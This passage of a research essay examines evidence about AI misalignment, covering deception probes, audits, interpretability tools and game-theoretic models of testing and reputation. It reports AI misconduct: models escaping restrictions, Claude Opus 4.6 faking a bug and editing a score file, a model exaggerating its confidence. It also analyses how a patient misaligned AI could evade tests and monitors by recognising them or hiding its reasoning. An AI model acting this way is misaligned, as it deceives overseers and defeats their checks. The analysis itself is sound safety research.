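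The AIs' own behaviour also affects which cases become known. In incidents OpenAI had disclosed earlier, models escaped their restrictions largely to report that they had finished a task, and Zvi points out that nobody would hear of escapes made for other reasons. The known incidents therefore probably overrepresent AIs that do not try to hide. They are good evidence that partly opposed behaviour exists, but the absence of hostile behaviour among them is weaker evidence that there are no hostile AIs.

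### Combining clean results

A developer whose credence is 20 per cent might hope to make up for weak evidence by collecting several kinds. Suppose its AI passes red-teaming, which divides the odds by Shlegeris's factor of 2, and then completes 1,322 clean tasks, which multiplies them by 4/15. Together, the two results multiply the odds by 2/15 and lower the credence to about 3 per cent, which would justify full cooperation.

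But the two results may not be independent, because a patient misaligned AI would behave well in both red-teaming and the 1,322 tasks. If red-teaming achieved its factor of 2 by exposing every careless AI, half of the misaligned ones, and no patient ones, then all the remaining misaligned AIs are patient. In that case the tasks provide no further evidence, and the credence stays at 11 per cent, where caution is still the best strategy. To find out whether the right figure is 3 or 11 per cent, the developer needs evidence that a misaligned AI can't produce simply by behaving well.

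## What interpretability and audits reveal about goals

An honest AI and a schemer may give the same answers, but if they would act differently given a real opportunity, something inside them must differ. Interpretability researchers look for that difference in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Activations seem much harder for a schemer to control than the words it uses to please a tester. But a test may miss the difference if the difference affects the activations only once the opportunity arrives.

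### The tools

A *probe* is a small program that sorts a model's activations into two groups. To build one that detects lying, researchers record the activations when the model has been told to lie and when it tells the truth, then fit a formula that separates the two sets. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags any total above a threshold. Probes take little compute, but each one is fitted to detect only the kind of thing its makers had examples of.

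Researchers can build a *feature dictionary* without examples of lying. A program called a sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it. This lets an investigator notice a feature for government regulation, for example, where they did not expect it.

In an *alignment audit*, people or AI agents search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour using any available tools, including ordinary conversation. To test how well audits and probes work, researchers train some models to misbehave in known ways, so they can check whether the methods detect it. They call these models *model organisms*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of humans.

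### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe on pairs of texts, one produced under instructions to be honest and the other under instructions to deceive. They reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could match the result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual word fragments instead of whole responses. Correcting it lowered the detection rate on a role-playing test from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

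For a developer with a credence of 20 per cent that its AI is hostile, a probe with sensitivity s and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is worth

**0.8 × 0.99 × 6 − 0.2 × (1 − s) × 90**

or zero if this is negative. At 96 per cent sensitivity, the probe is worth 4.03, not far short of the 4.8 that perfect information would be worth. At 73.2 per cent it is worth nothing to a developer choosing between caution and cooperation, because the break-even sensitivity is 73.6 per cent. If equilibrium play is also available, the probe is worth 0.77. A clean result then lowers the credence to 6.3 per cent, which is low enough to relax supervision but not to end it.

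Even these values overstate the evidence, because the calculation treats rates for single responses as if they were rates for whole AIs. A lie detector cannot catch a hostile AI that happens to tell the truth. The developer could ask more questions to give the AI more opportunities to lie, but that also makes false alarms more likely. If each honest answer independently has a 1 per cent chance of setting off the probe, an AI that answers 50 questions honestly has about a 40 per cent chance of being flagged at least once.

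Researchers often summarise a detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be weak. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for agents that falsify things has an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flags 2 per cent of innocent steps, it catches only 56.8 per cent of the falsifying agents' records. At 1 per cent, it catches 18.9 per cent. If these were rates for whole AIs, neither setting would give a developer with a credence of 20 per cent enough reason to give up caution. A developer with a credence of 5 per cent, which already cooperates, would gain 2.44 from the looser setting and 0.79 from the stricter one, so it should accept the extra false alarms.

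Lies told on instruction may also be easier to detect than other lies. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.94 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 on one with 70 billion, but these figures pool instructed lies with unprompted ones. The detector flagged 9 per cent of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2 per cent of the larger model's. The paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. This explanation gives a developer little reassurance, because a schemer has good reason to prefer subtle lies.

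Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on models trained to lie, as well as on models instructed to lie. They trained 13 models to hide a belief or a habit. One of them reasons in its chain of thought that the user is a woman, chooses French word endings to match, and then denies knowing the user's gender. The three detectors used either the model's activations or the probabilities it gave to possible answers. On instructed lies, their median *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained liars it fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. If the best detector still had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean that it caught about 31 per cent of lies. A clean result would then lower a 20 per cent credence that the model was lying only to about 15 per cent.

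A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the chain of thought, scored much higher, at 0.82. But the judge had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had verified the hidden beliefs by reading the chain of thought and had discarded responses in which it showed no clear sign of them.

The most direct way to get evidence about an AI's goals from a lie detector would be to ask the AI what its goals are and check whether its answer is a lie. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors cannot support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95 per cent confidence, though the detectors may be useful alongside other tools. The method would also fail with an AI that does not know its own goals, and the researchers think training could probably produce such an AI.

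### Audits of models with secrets

An audit can look for a bad goal before the AI has lied about it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to believe that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. The model exploited these biases and hid that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The techniques available to them included feature dictionaries. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

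Three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate between about 19 and 99 per cent. Because the exercise had only one target model, it also could not show how often a team would report a hidden goal in a model that had none.

Human audits are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the secret cannot audit the same model blind again. AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 target models instead of one. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to a preference for Russia's interests, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess. The agent investigates each model, then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with conversation alone, and between 52 and 58 per cent with the best tools, which used a second AI to write many varied prompts for the target and did not look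 inside the model.

Interpretability tools were less useful. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models with tougher training against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse. The agent often failed to use what the tools found. For example, in a model that cheats on programming tests, the feature dictionary showed features for the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Better auditors might therefore get more out of the same tools.

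These success rates cannot be used in the value formula because every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the agent never has to decide whether a model has one. An agent that must make ten guesses about a model with no hidden behavior will be wrong ten times. One tool, which alters a model's activations to make it more honest, caused models to report misalignment they did not have. To measure a likelihood ratio, a benchmark would have to include unmodified models and require the agent to judge whether each model has a hidden behavior.

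### Words the model does not write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared misaligned and non-misaligned models. Their tool, the J-lens, lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. It estimates this from the activations' average effect across a thousand varied texts. The list often includes words that the model never writes.

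When the J-lens was applied to the model from the 2025 blind audit, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words as the model began its answers, even to questions as neutral as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a version trained without the hidden objective. For a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were common in the J-lens readings on 40 ordinary coding requests. They were almost absent from the readings of a baseline model that had not learned to cheat.

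The J-lens can therefore reveal a difference between two models on a request where their behaviour doesn't show one. But each comparison used only one innocent model, so the false-alarm rate across models is almost unknown, no matter how many prompts the researchers tried. The researchers also knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list of mostly ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

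Anthropic has also applied the J-lens to cases from its pre-release audits of models. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. The J-lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" before anything in its text suggested deception. In another, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system being scored, and the J-lens showed "manipulation". The misconduct was visible without the tool, but the readings added evidence that the model knew what it was doing, which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

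In a case from the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, an auditor fed the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and the model left them out of its answer. This looks like hiding bad news about its developer, but the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had probably recognised the results as a trick. Yet "fake" and "fraud" also appeared when Opus 4.6 passed off a subordinate AI's approval as a human's. A program that counted suspicious words would have flagged both models without distinguishing detecting a deception from committing one.

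Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might not appear in the J-lens at all. Finding nothing suspicious with the J-lens is therefore weaker evidence than finding something suspicious, as is also true of behavioural tests.

### From constructed models to real ones

Nobody has a collection of highly capable AIs that became misaligned by themselves, so developers have to estimate detection rates using models that researchers told or trained to misbehave. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much detection depends on the way a model is trained. They used seven methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the quirk far more easily in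 some models than in others.

Quirks that the researchers mixed into a model's normal training were often harder to find than quirks they added afterwards, and quirks learned from another model's outputs were usually harder still. Misalignment that arose by itself would presumably come from normal training, so detection rates for quirks added afterwards may overstate how often audits would find it. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, and a quirk such as a taste for Italian food is very different from a plan to deceive.

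Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend checking that a model built to misbehave not only does so but also keeps its general abilities, and that its reasoning and activations still look natural. Otherwise, a tool meant to detect the misbehaviour may instead detect damage done by the training.

Constructed models can also make lie detectors look worse than they are. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex with no belief behind it. In either case the model isn't lying, so a detector that doesn't flag the statement is correct. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Proving that a model believes otherwise is difficult because it is itself a kind of lie detection, so any test set of verified lies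 contains only lies that someone already had a way to detect.

A developer can still work out how confident it must be that the probe's original sensitivity of 96 per cent carries over to its own AI. Cooney and colleagues' version of the 2025 probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on the trained liars, which at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean catching about 5 per cent of lies. Suppose the sensitivity on the developer's AI is either 96 or 5 per cent. For a single result, only the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, matters. To reach the break-even sensitivity of 73.6 per cent, the developer must be at least 75 per cent sure that the higher figure carries over. For a move to equilibrium play, 61 per cent is enough. Given how much the results vary with training, even 61 per cent looks too confident.

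### A layer of defence

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people who see the flaws in behavioural tests often fail to hold interpretability to the same standard. Models pack many concepts into the same numbers, and the tools for separating them make errors. Finding no sign of deception does not prove there is none, because the deception may be in a part of the model that nobody has understood.

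One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Nanda worried that the understood part might still contain things the researchers thought they had excluded. Another reader estimated that the best current explanations account for 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of a model that they try to explain.

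Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Whether a developer needs that much depends on the stakes. With a credence of 20 per cent, a gain of 6 and a loss of 90, a developer needs a sensitivity of 73.6 per cent if the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. If the loss is 9,000 instead, the developer needs 99.7 per cent, and no existing method comes near that against trained or unprompted deception. For smaller decisions, a flawed tool may be good enough.

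Nanda still sees a use for interpretability. Its errors may differ from those of behavioural tests, so it can provide what Nanda calls a "de-correlated signal" and serve as one layer of defence among several. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that by the end of 2025 the DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and was working on methods it could check against practical tasks. Nanda also told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about becoming "a big convert to probes".

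Buck Shlegeris agreed with most of the argument but pointed out that a developer who finds a deceptive AI may also need to convince other people that it is deceptive. He doubted that non-behavioural methods could convince them.

### Evidence that convinces the people who decide

In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that people will need to see an AI do something they can recognise as bad before they take strong action. Suppose an interpretability tool indicates that an AI's proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but no human can see why, even after an explanation. Greenblatt argues that this would not persuade a company to do anything drastic, even if the tool had excellent theoretical and experimental support.

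Greenblatt still sees uses for evidence from inside a model. It could lead researchers to an input on which the AI does something plainly bad, although they must not search too hard, as with red-teaming. It could also help show that an act of sabotage was deliberate. Staff who accept the evidence could change how they supervise the AI, as long as doing so has few drawbacks.

Some critics expected internal evidence to become more persuasive with experience. One compared it to medicine, where doctors act on abnormal brain recordings in patients with no outward symptoms because those patterns have predicted illness before. Greenblatt accepted that a tool with confirmed successes would be more convincing, but thought it might need many of them, in models the public was using. Other critics objected that few researchers plan to stop at an internal reading. If a probe for deception fires, researchers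 would investigate until they had behavioural evidence or knew it was a false alarm. Another critic doubted that bad behaviour is so persuasive, because a chatbot's abuse of a user had made the news and seemed to change little. A reader in Europe replied that policy experts there do cite the case.

Much of this disagreement is about whose credence the evidence has to move. Suppose a researcher and an executive both think there is a 2 per cent chance that their company's AI is hostile, and the company is cooperating with it. The AI is then flagged by a probe that is described as flagging 73.2 per cent of hostile AIs and 1 per cent of others. The researcher trusts those rates, so the likelihood ratio is 73.2 and the researcher's credence rises to 60 per cent. The executive thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the probe works as described, and a 90 per cent chance that it is broken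 and flags a tenth of all AIs at random. For the executive, the likelihood ratio is about 1.8 and the credence rises to 3.5 per cent, which is still low enough for full cooperation.

If the executive makes the decision, the probe is worth nothing to the company, though by the researcher's estimate it would have been worth 1.26. The executive has some reason for doubt, because a coding mistake seems to have inflated the best-known result of this kind from 73 to 96 per cent.

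The company can narrow the gap before the test. The researcher could demonstrate the probe on a mixture of innocent models and models with known secrets, and the executive could commit to a response if the probe flags the model being tested. Greenblatt also suggests such commitments, perhaps legally binding ones. Without a commitment, the researcher has to treat the flag as a lead and look for misconduct that the executive can see.

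Greenblatt's argument is about alarms, and a company that acts on an alarm has to give something up. Accepting a clean result requires no sacrifice, so an executive who would dismiss a probe's warning may readily accept its clean result as a reason to trust the AI, even though the same doubts apply to both.

### Combining evidence from inside and outside

A developer can multiply the likelihood ratios of a behavioural test and an internal one only if the results are independent given whether the AI is aligned. Suppose again that half of misaligned AIs are careless and half are patient, and that red-teaming catches every careless one but no patient or aligned ones. A developer with a 20 per cent credence that its AI is misaligned runs both red-teaming and the probe with 73.2 per cent sensitivity, and gets clean results from both. Red-teaming alone would lower the credence to 11 per cent. The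 effect of adding the probe depends on which misaligned AIs it misses.

| Misaligned AIs that the probe misses | Credence after two clean results | Best strategy |
|---|---:|---|
| Careless and patient ones equally often | 3.3% | Cooperative play |
| Only patient ones | 6.3% | Equilibrium play |
| Only careless ones | 0% | Cooperative play |

Multiplying the ratios gives the right answer only in the first row. In the second, the probe catches every AI that red-teaming catches, so red-teaming adds nothing. In the third, each test catches what the other misses, so multiplying greatly understates their combined value. Nanda's extra layer is most useful in this third case, and a probe can provide it without being especially accurate overall.

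There are several reasons to worry about the second row. A patient AI that does honest work during a test may have no deceptive thoughts for a probe to find. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that in an earlier benchmark, detectors often failed on unfamiliar kinds of lie, particularly when the lie could not be identified from the transcript alone, which is when a developer most needs evidence from inside the model. If the developer trains the AI until a probe stops flagging it, the AI may learn to evade the probe. An AI that recognises a test may be able to defeat both kinds of evidence.

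Some evidence from activations is really evidence about behaviour. The probe in *AgentDecept* read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of what another model, Google's Gemini, had done. The probe may be a good way to read those records, but it cannot reveal anything about Gemini that they leave out. Interpretability tools can also share mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues gave the J-lens to an auditing agent and scored the agent on eighteen claims whose answers relied on another interpretability tool, so agreement could mean that both tools were wrong.

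To find out which row applies, researchers can run an internal test on constructed models that have already passed the behavioural tests, then use the detection rate from that group in the second multiplication. AuditBench provides a rough version of this comparison. One set of its models expresses scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws come up. In the easiest of these models to audit, the auditing agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using conversation alone, and in eight using a feature dictionary. But two of the tools that only send the model varied prompts exposed it in 15, so better behavioural testing would also have caught what the feature dictionary caught and conversation missed.

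## Evidence from an AI that knows it is being judged

The calculations so far treated a test's detection rate as fixed, which works if the AI behaves as it would have without the test. But a misaligned AI that expects the test can adapt its behaviour, and the detection rate then depends on what the AI thinks the developer will do with the result.

If neither the AI nor anyone who shaped it expected the test, the AI's behaviour is a fact that the developer doesn't know yet, like the strength of a batch of steel. The developer only has to work out the value of information, without any game theory. An image classifier from the 2010s was in this position. Today's models may also be in this position for some interpretability tools, if they have not yet learned what those tools can detect.

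Sometimes the AI doesn't know about the test but its developer does. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models a company that trains an AI for an outside evaluator's benchmark. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the company has no reason to improve the AI at anything else. Drawing the tasks at random and keeping them secret gives the company a reason to train more broadly. But each round of results reveals more about which tasks the evaluator favours, so the benefit fades unless the evaluator keeps adding new kinds of task. The paper concerns ability, but a developer that retrains an AI until it passes a familiar test of its goals creates the same pressure to do well only on the test, even if nobody at the company intends this.

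The hardest case is an AI that reasons about the test. Suppose a hostile AI sometimes recognises the earlier test, which has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. For a developer with a credence of 20 per cent that the AI is hostile, a clean result justifies cooperative play only if the test's sensitivity is at least 76 per cent. The sensitivity falls below that once the AI recognises the test more than about 16 per cent of the time. A clean result can justify a move to equilibrium play until the AI recognises the test more than about 29 per cent of the time.

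If a developer already trusts its AI and puts the chance that it is hostile at 5 per cent, the test is still useful as a warning until hostile AIs recognise it about 86 per cent of the time. As AIs get better at recognising tests, a pass therefore stops being a good reason to extend trust long before a fail stops being a good reason to withdraw it.

These limits assume that the AI misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise the test. Careful AIs could also behave well whenever they are unsure if they are being tested, and then the test would catch even fewer misaligned AIs.

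### Pooling and separating

Different types of AI *pool* when they behave alike, and *separate* when they behave differently enough for an observer to tell them apart. If aligned and hostile AIs pool on a test, a clean result is no evidence that an AI is aligned. If they separate completely, a single result shows which type it is. In cases between these two, hostile AIs imitate aligned ones some of the time.

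Whether a hostile AI imitates an aligned one depends on how much it would lose and gain by doing so. Suppose full access is worth 90 to a hostile AI, and passing a test means doing useful work worth 1 to the developer, which the hostile AI counts as a loss of 1. It would still come out ahead after 50 such tests. To separate the two types, a test must be easy for an aligned AI to pass but make a hostile one lose more than the trust is worth. Small pieces of honest work fail this requirement because either type can do them with little loss.

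### Building a reputation and spending it

Economists studied this problem long before it arose for AI. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and whose reliability can be judged only by their actions. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful services. This gives an enemy a reason to do the same until it can gain more by exploiting the trust it has built.

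In one example, an AI does a small job and then a large one, and the developer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is hostile. In the small job, the developer gains 1 from good work and loses 5 from treachery, which it always notices. In the large job, trusting the AI gains the developer 6 over caution if the AI is aligned and loses it 90 if the AI is hostile. A hostile AI gains whatever the developer loses.

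- Suppose the developer trusts every AI that did the small job well. A hostile AI then does it well too, because giving up 1 in order to gain 90 is better than taking 5 at once.
- If all hostile AIs do that, good work is no evidence of alignment. The credence stays at 20 per cent, and the developer should be cautious in the large job.
- If the developer is going to be cautious anyway, a hostile AI has nothing to wait for and takes its 5 in the small job. Good work would then prove alignment, and the developer should trust the AI after all.

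The equilibrium lies between these extremes. A hostile AI does the small job well with probability 4/15, which lowers the credence after good work to 1/16, where the developer is indifferent. The developer then trusts the AI with probability 1/15, which makes a hostile AI indifferent between striking now and waiting. The small job exposes 73 per cent of hostile AIs, but the developer can expect no gain over caution from the large job, because the remaining hostile AIs cancel out the benefit of trusting the aligned ones. The developer's only gain is an average of 0.12 from the small job itself.

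*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models imitation over many rounds. A monopolist faces a series of possible competitors, one at a time. A "strong" monopolist enjoys fighting a price war against anyone who enters its market. A "weak" one loses by fighting and would fight only to deter later competitors. In the paper's worked example, the competitors believe there is a 10 per cent chance that the monopolist is strong. A competitor that enters gains 0.5 if the monopolist gives way and loses 0.5 if the monopolist fights.

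If everyone knew that the monopolist was weak, its threats would be useless. It would give way to the last competitor, because nobody would be left to frighten. Fighting the second-last competitor would then achieve nothing either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. A 10 per cent doubt is enough to stop this unravelling:

- *Five or more competitors left.* A weak monopolist would certainly fight, just as a strong one would. Nobody enters, and nobody learns anything.
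- *Four left.* A weak monopolist would now give way some of the time if challenged, but the risk of a fight still keeps the competitor out.
- *Three left.* The competitor enters. A weak monopolist fights with probability 1/3, and a fight raises the credence that it is strong from 10 to 25 per cent.
- *Two left.* After a fight in the previous round, the competitor is indifferent about entering. If it enters, a weak monopolist again fights with probability 1/3, and another fight raises the credence to 50 per cent.
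- *The last one.* A weak monopolist always gives way.

A strong monopolist corresponds to an aligned AI, which behaves the same way whether or not anyone is left to impress, and a weak one to a misaligned AI that behaves well only to keep later opportunities. In the model, both types act alike throughout the early rounds, so the credence stays at 10 per cent whether there are ten of those rounds or a thousand. Behaviour becomes informative only when the misaligned type has few later opportunities left to lose.

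This undermines the rule that a developer should give an AI more access as its clean record grows. The earlier figure of 1,322 clean tasks depends on the assumption that a misaligned AI misbehaves at a fixed rate, but an AI that could be promoted to more access has a reason to misbehave less. Suppose each promotion doubles the damage a hostile AI could do. It should wait for the next promotion whenever it thinks its chance of getting one is better than even. If its access will stay the same and the developer might replace it any week, it gains nothing by waiting and risks losing the opportunity. A clean record at a constant level of access is therefore better evidence than one the AI built while its access was growing, provided that the access was worth abusing and the AI did not expect more.

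An AI's conduct shortly before its retirement is therefore also better evidence of its goals than its conduct in the first month, provided the AI cares only about its own opportunities. An AI that wants its successors to be trusted still has a reason to behave well just before it is retired.

A good reputation can even make dishonesty less risky. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI that reports how confident it is of success before a user decides whether to hand over a task, and earns a fee for each task it is given. Some AIs report honestly, while strategic ones report whatever earns the most in fees over two rounds. Honest reporting by every AI cannot be an equilibrium, because a user who believed every confident report would put any failure down to bad luck, and an AI would then lose nothing by making a false claim. A strategic AI claims high confidence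 on every task when the user trusts it enough to forgive a failure. It exaggerates only some of the time when one failure would end her trust and it cares enough about the next fee.

In this model, the user sees how a task turns out only if she delegates it. An AI that expects to fail can therefore report low confidence to avoid being seen to fail. A track record has the same weakness if the AI has any influence over which tasks it receives, since the record may look clean only because the AI avoided the tasks that would have exposed it.

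Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the AI's role and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 98 per cent of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56 per cent of those it would probably fail, so a confident report was only about 1.8 times as likely on the easier tasks. The researchers calculated that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of the possible gains from delegation. About 71 per cent of that loss came from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could not recover that part. The game gave the model a reason to exaggerate, so the experiment shows how it reports under that incentive but not that it has such a motive in ordinary use.

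### Committing to test

Testing can change behaviour as well as reveal it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate another to see what it will do. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI to manage it. If the AI manages the money honestly, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble might have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. If Alice has no way to check, she expects theft and refuses the offer.

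Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and learn whether it will steal. If she always checked, Bobble would always supply an honest AI, and she would be wasting $7,000 each time. But if she stopped checking, Bobble would go back to supplying one that steals. In the equilibrium where they do business, Bobble supplies a thieving AI 7 per cent of the time, and Alice checks with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the AI without checking. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

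The 7 per cent comes from the value of perfect information, which is pL for someone who would otherwise cooperate. Here that is 7 per cent of $100,000, or $7,000, which is the price of the check. In the earlier calculations, p described an AI with fixed goals, but in this game Bobble chooses p and cheats just often enough to make the check worth its price. A cheaper check would make Bobble cheat less without making Alice check more often. If it cost $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1 per cent of the time, and Alice would still check with probability 5/6.

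Alice earns even more if she can commit to checking every time. Bobble's best response is then to always be honest, and Alice earns $18,000. She would earn almost $19,200 if she could convince Bobble that she will check at random with a probability slightly above five in six. Commitment also removes a worse equilibrium of the original game, in which Bobble nearly always cheats and Alice walks away without checking.

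A promise to test is also easier to keep than a promise to be honest. Alice would save $7,000 by skipping the test, while Bobble would gain an extra $125,000 by stealing. She could remove her temptation by paying the programmer in advance and showing Bobble the receipt. A regulator could similarly remove an AI developer's temptation by requiring the test or paying for it. The developer must also commit to acting on the result, since a test doesn't deter misconduct if failing it has no consequences.

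Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps in a class of games like this one. If the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player, and simulation takes few enough resources, some equilibrium leaves both sides better off than any equilibrium without simulation. Against a hostile AI, only the developer can benefit, because in a zero-sum game the option to simulate never leaves the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off.

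The results assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate and that the system Alice tests is the one she will use. In the example, Bobble does the strategic thinking and the AI follows instructions. A misaligned AI could take over Bobble's role if it had a chance to plan unobserved, and could then appear innocent when tested. The most important assumption is that the AI cannot tell the simulation from reality. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to arrange as AIs become more capable.

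### Tests that look like real work

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes safety testing in general as based on the same assumption. *Imperfect recall* means an agent can forget something it once knew. A developer can impose it on an AI by starting each task with a blank memory, so the AI cannot tell how often it has done the task before or whether this time is real or a test.

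Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse a developer that cannot restrict a possibly misaligned AI or punish it, but can run such tests. If the developer commits to a testing plan, the tests *screen* AIs, because some misaligned ones misbehave and fail. They also *discipline* the rest, which behave better in the real task because they might still be in a test. With enough tests, the developer can screen or discipline as thoroughly as it likes.

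In a simplified example, a hostile AI wants only to do harm in the real job, and the developer deploys it only if it passes n identical tests. The AI cannot tell the tests from the real job, so it misbehaves with the same probability m each time. It succeeds if it behaves well in all n tests and then misbehaves in the real job, which happens with probability (1 − m)ⁿm. The AI maximizes this probability by setting m to 1/(n + 1).

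| Tests before the real job | Chance of misbehaving each time | Chance of harm in the real job |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 3.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.4% |

With nine tests, 61 per cent of hostile AIs fail at least one. A developer that initially put the chance of hostility at 20 per cent still puts it at 8.8 per cent after nine clean results, which is above the switching credence of 1/16. The developer should cooperate anyway, because the 1/16 threshold is for a hostile AI that is certain to betray the developer, and this one will do so only one time in ten. Across all AIs, cooperating after nine clean tests gains 4.8 from the aligned ones and loses about 0.7 to harm.

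The tests must offer the same temptation as the real job, and Shlegeris pointed out about red-teaming that the most tempting situations are the hardest to fake. The AI must also have no clue about which tasks are tests. If it knew of a detail found only in real work, it could behave well whenever that detail was missing, and the tests would neither screen nor discipline it. Weaker clues do less damage. Chen and colleagues show that tests still have a screening effect when the AI has partial information about whether the task is real. The effect also remains when the developer cannot commit to a testing plan, but then testing helps only if the AI has imperfect recall.

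### When better information makes things worse

Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff, assumes that nobody else reacts to the evidence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) constructs a small game in which another player does react. A defender can guess which of two equally likely states the world is in, or decline to guess. At the same time, an attacker chooses left or right. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

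| Defender | Attacker plays left | Attacker plays right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

An uninformed defender declines, because a wrong guess is so damaging. The attacker expects this and plays right, and the defender gets 3. Now suppose an adviser privately tells the defender the true state. Whatever the attacker does, guessing correctly is better for the defender than declining, so the defender guesses. But the attacker knows about the adviser, so it switches to left, and the defender gets 2 instead of the 3 it got without the adviser.

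The loss comes from the attacker knowing that the defender is informed, not from the information itself. If the defender had learned the state without the attacker suspecting, the attacker would still have played right and the defender would have got 4. Mattsson and colleagues credit the general point to Thomas Schelling, who wrote about it in 1960. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a related loss, in which nobody can insure against fire once everybody knows whose house will burn down.

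A developer could lose a source of evidence if its AI knows which detection methods the developer uses. Suppose staff read the AI's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Once the AI knows this, it may keep thoughts of misconduct out of its writing.

An adviser's silence can also reveal information. In another game from the same paper, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell which makes only a minor attack. If the defender is strong, an adviser who wants to help can prove it publicly, which prevents any attack. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Similarly, if a company publishes its detection rates whenever they are high, its AIs may infer that the rates are low when it publishes nothing. In both games, the adviser could avoid the harm by committing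 in advance to reveal nothing.

Inspection can also destroy cooperation that depends on privacy. Kovařík and colleagues describe two people who could run a profitable business together, with one keeping the proceeds in a password-protected account. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, he will steal the money, so the first refuses to go into business. Both would be better off if simulation were impractical.

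Whether a developer should announce a test depends on what the test is for. Alice's check deters Bobble only because Bobble knows about it, but a test of what an AI does when it believes it is unobserved has to stay secret, so one method cannot easily serve both purposes. Secrecy is also hard to maintain against AIs that learn from public text.

### Paying an AI to disclose its goals

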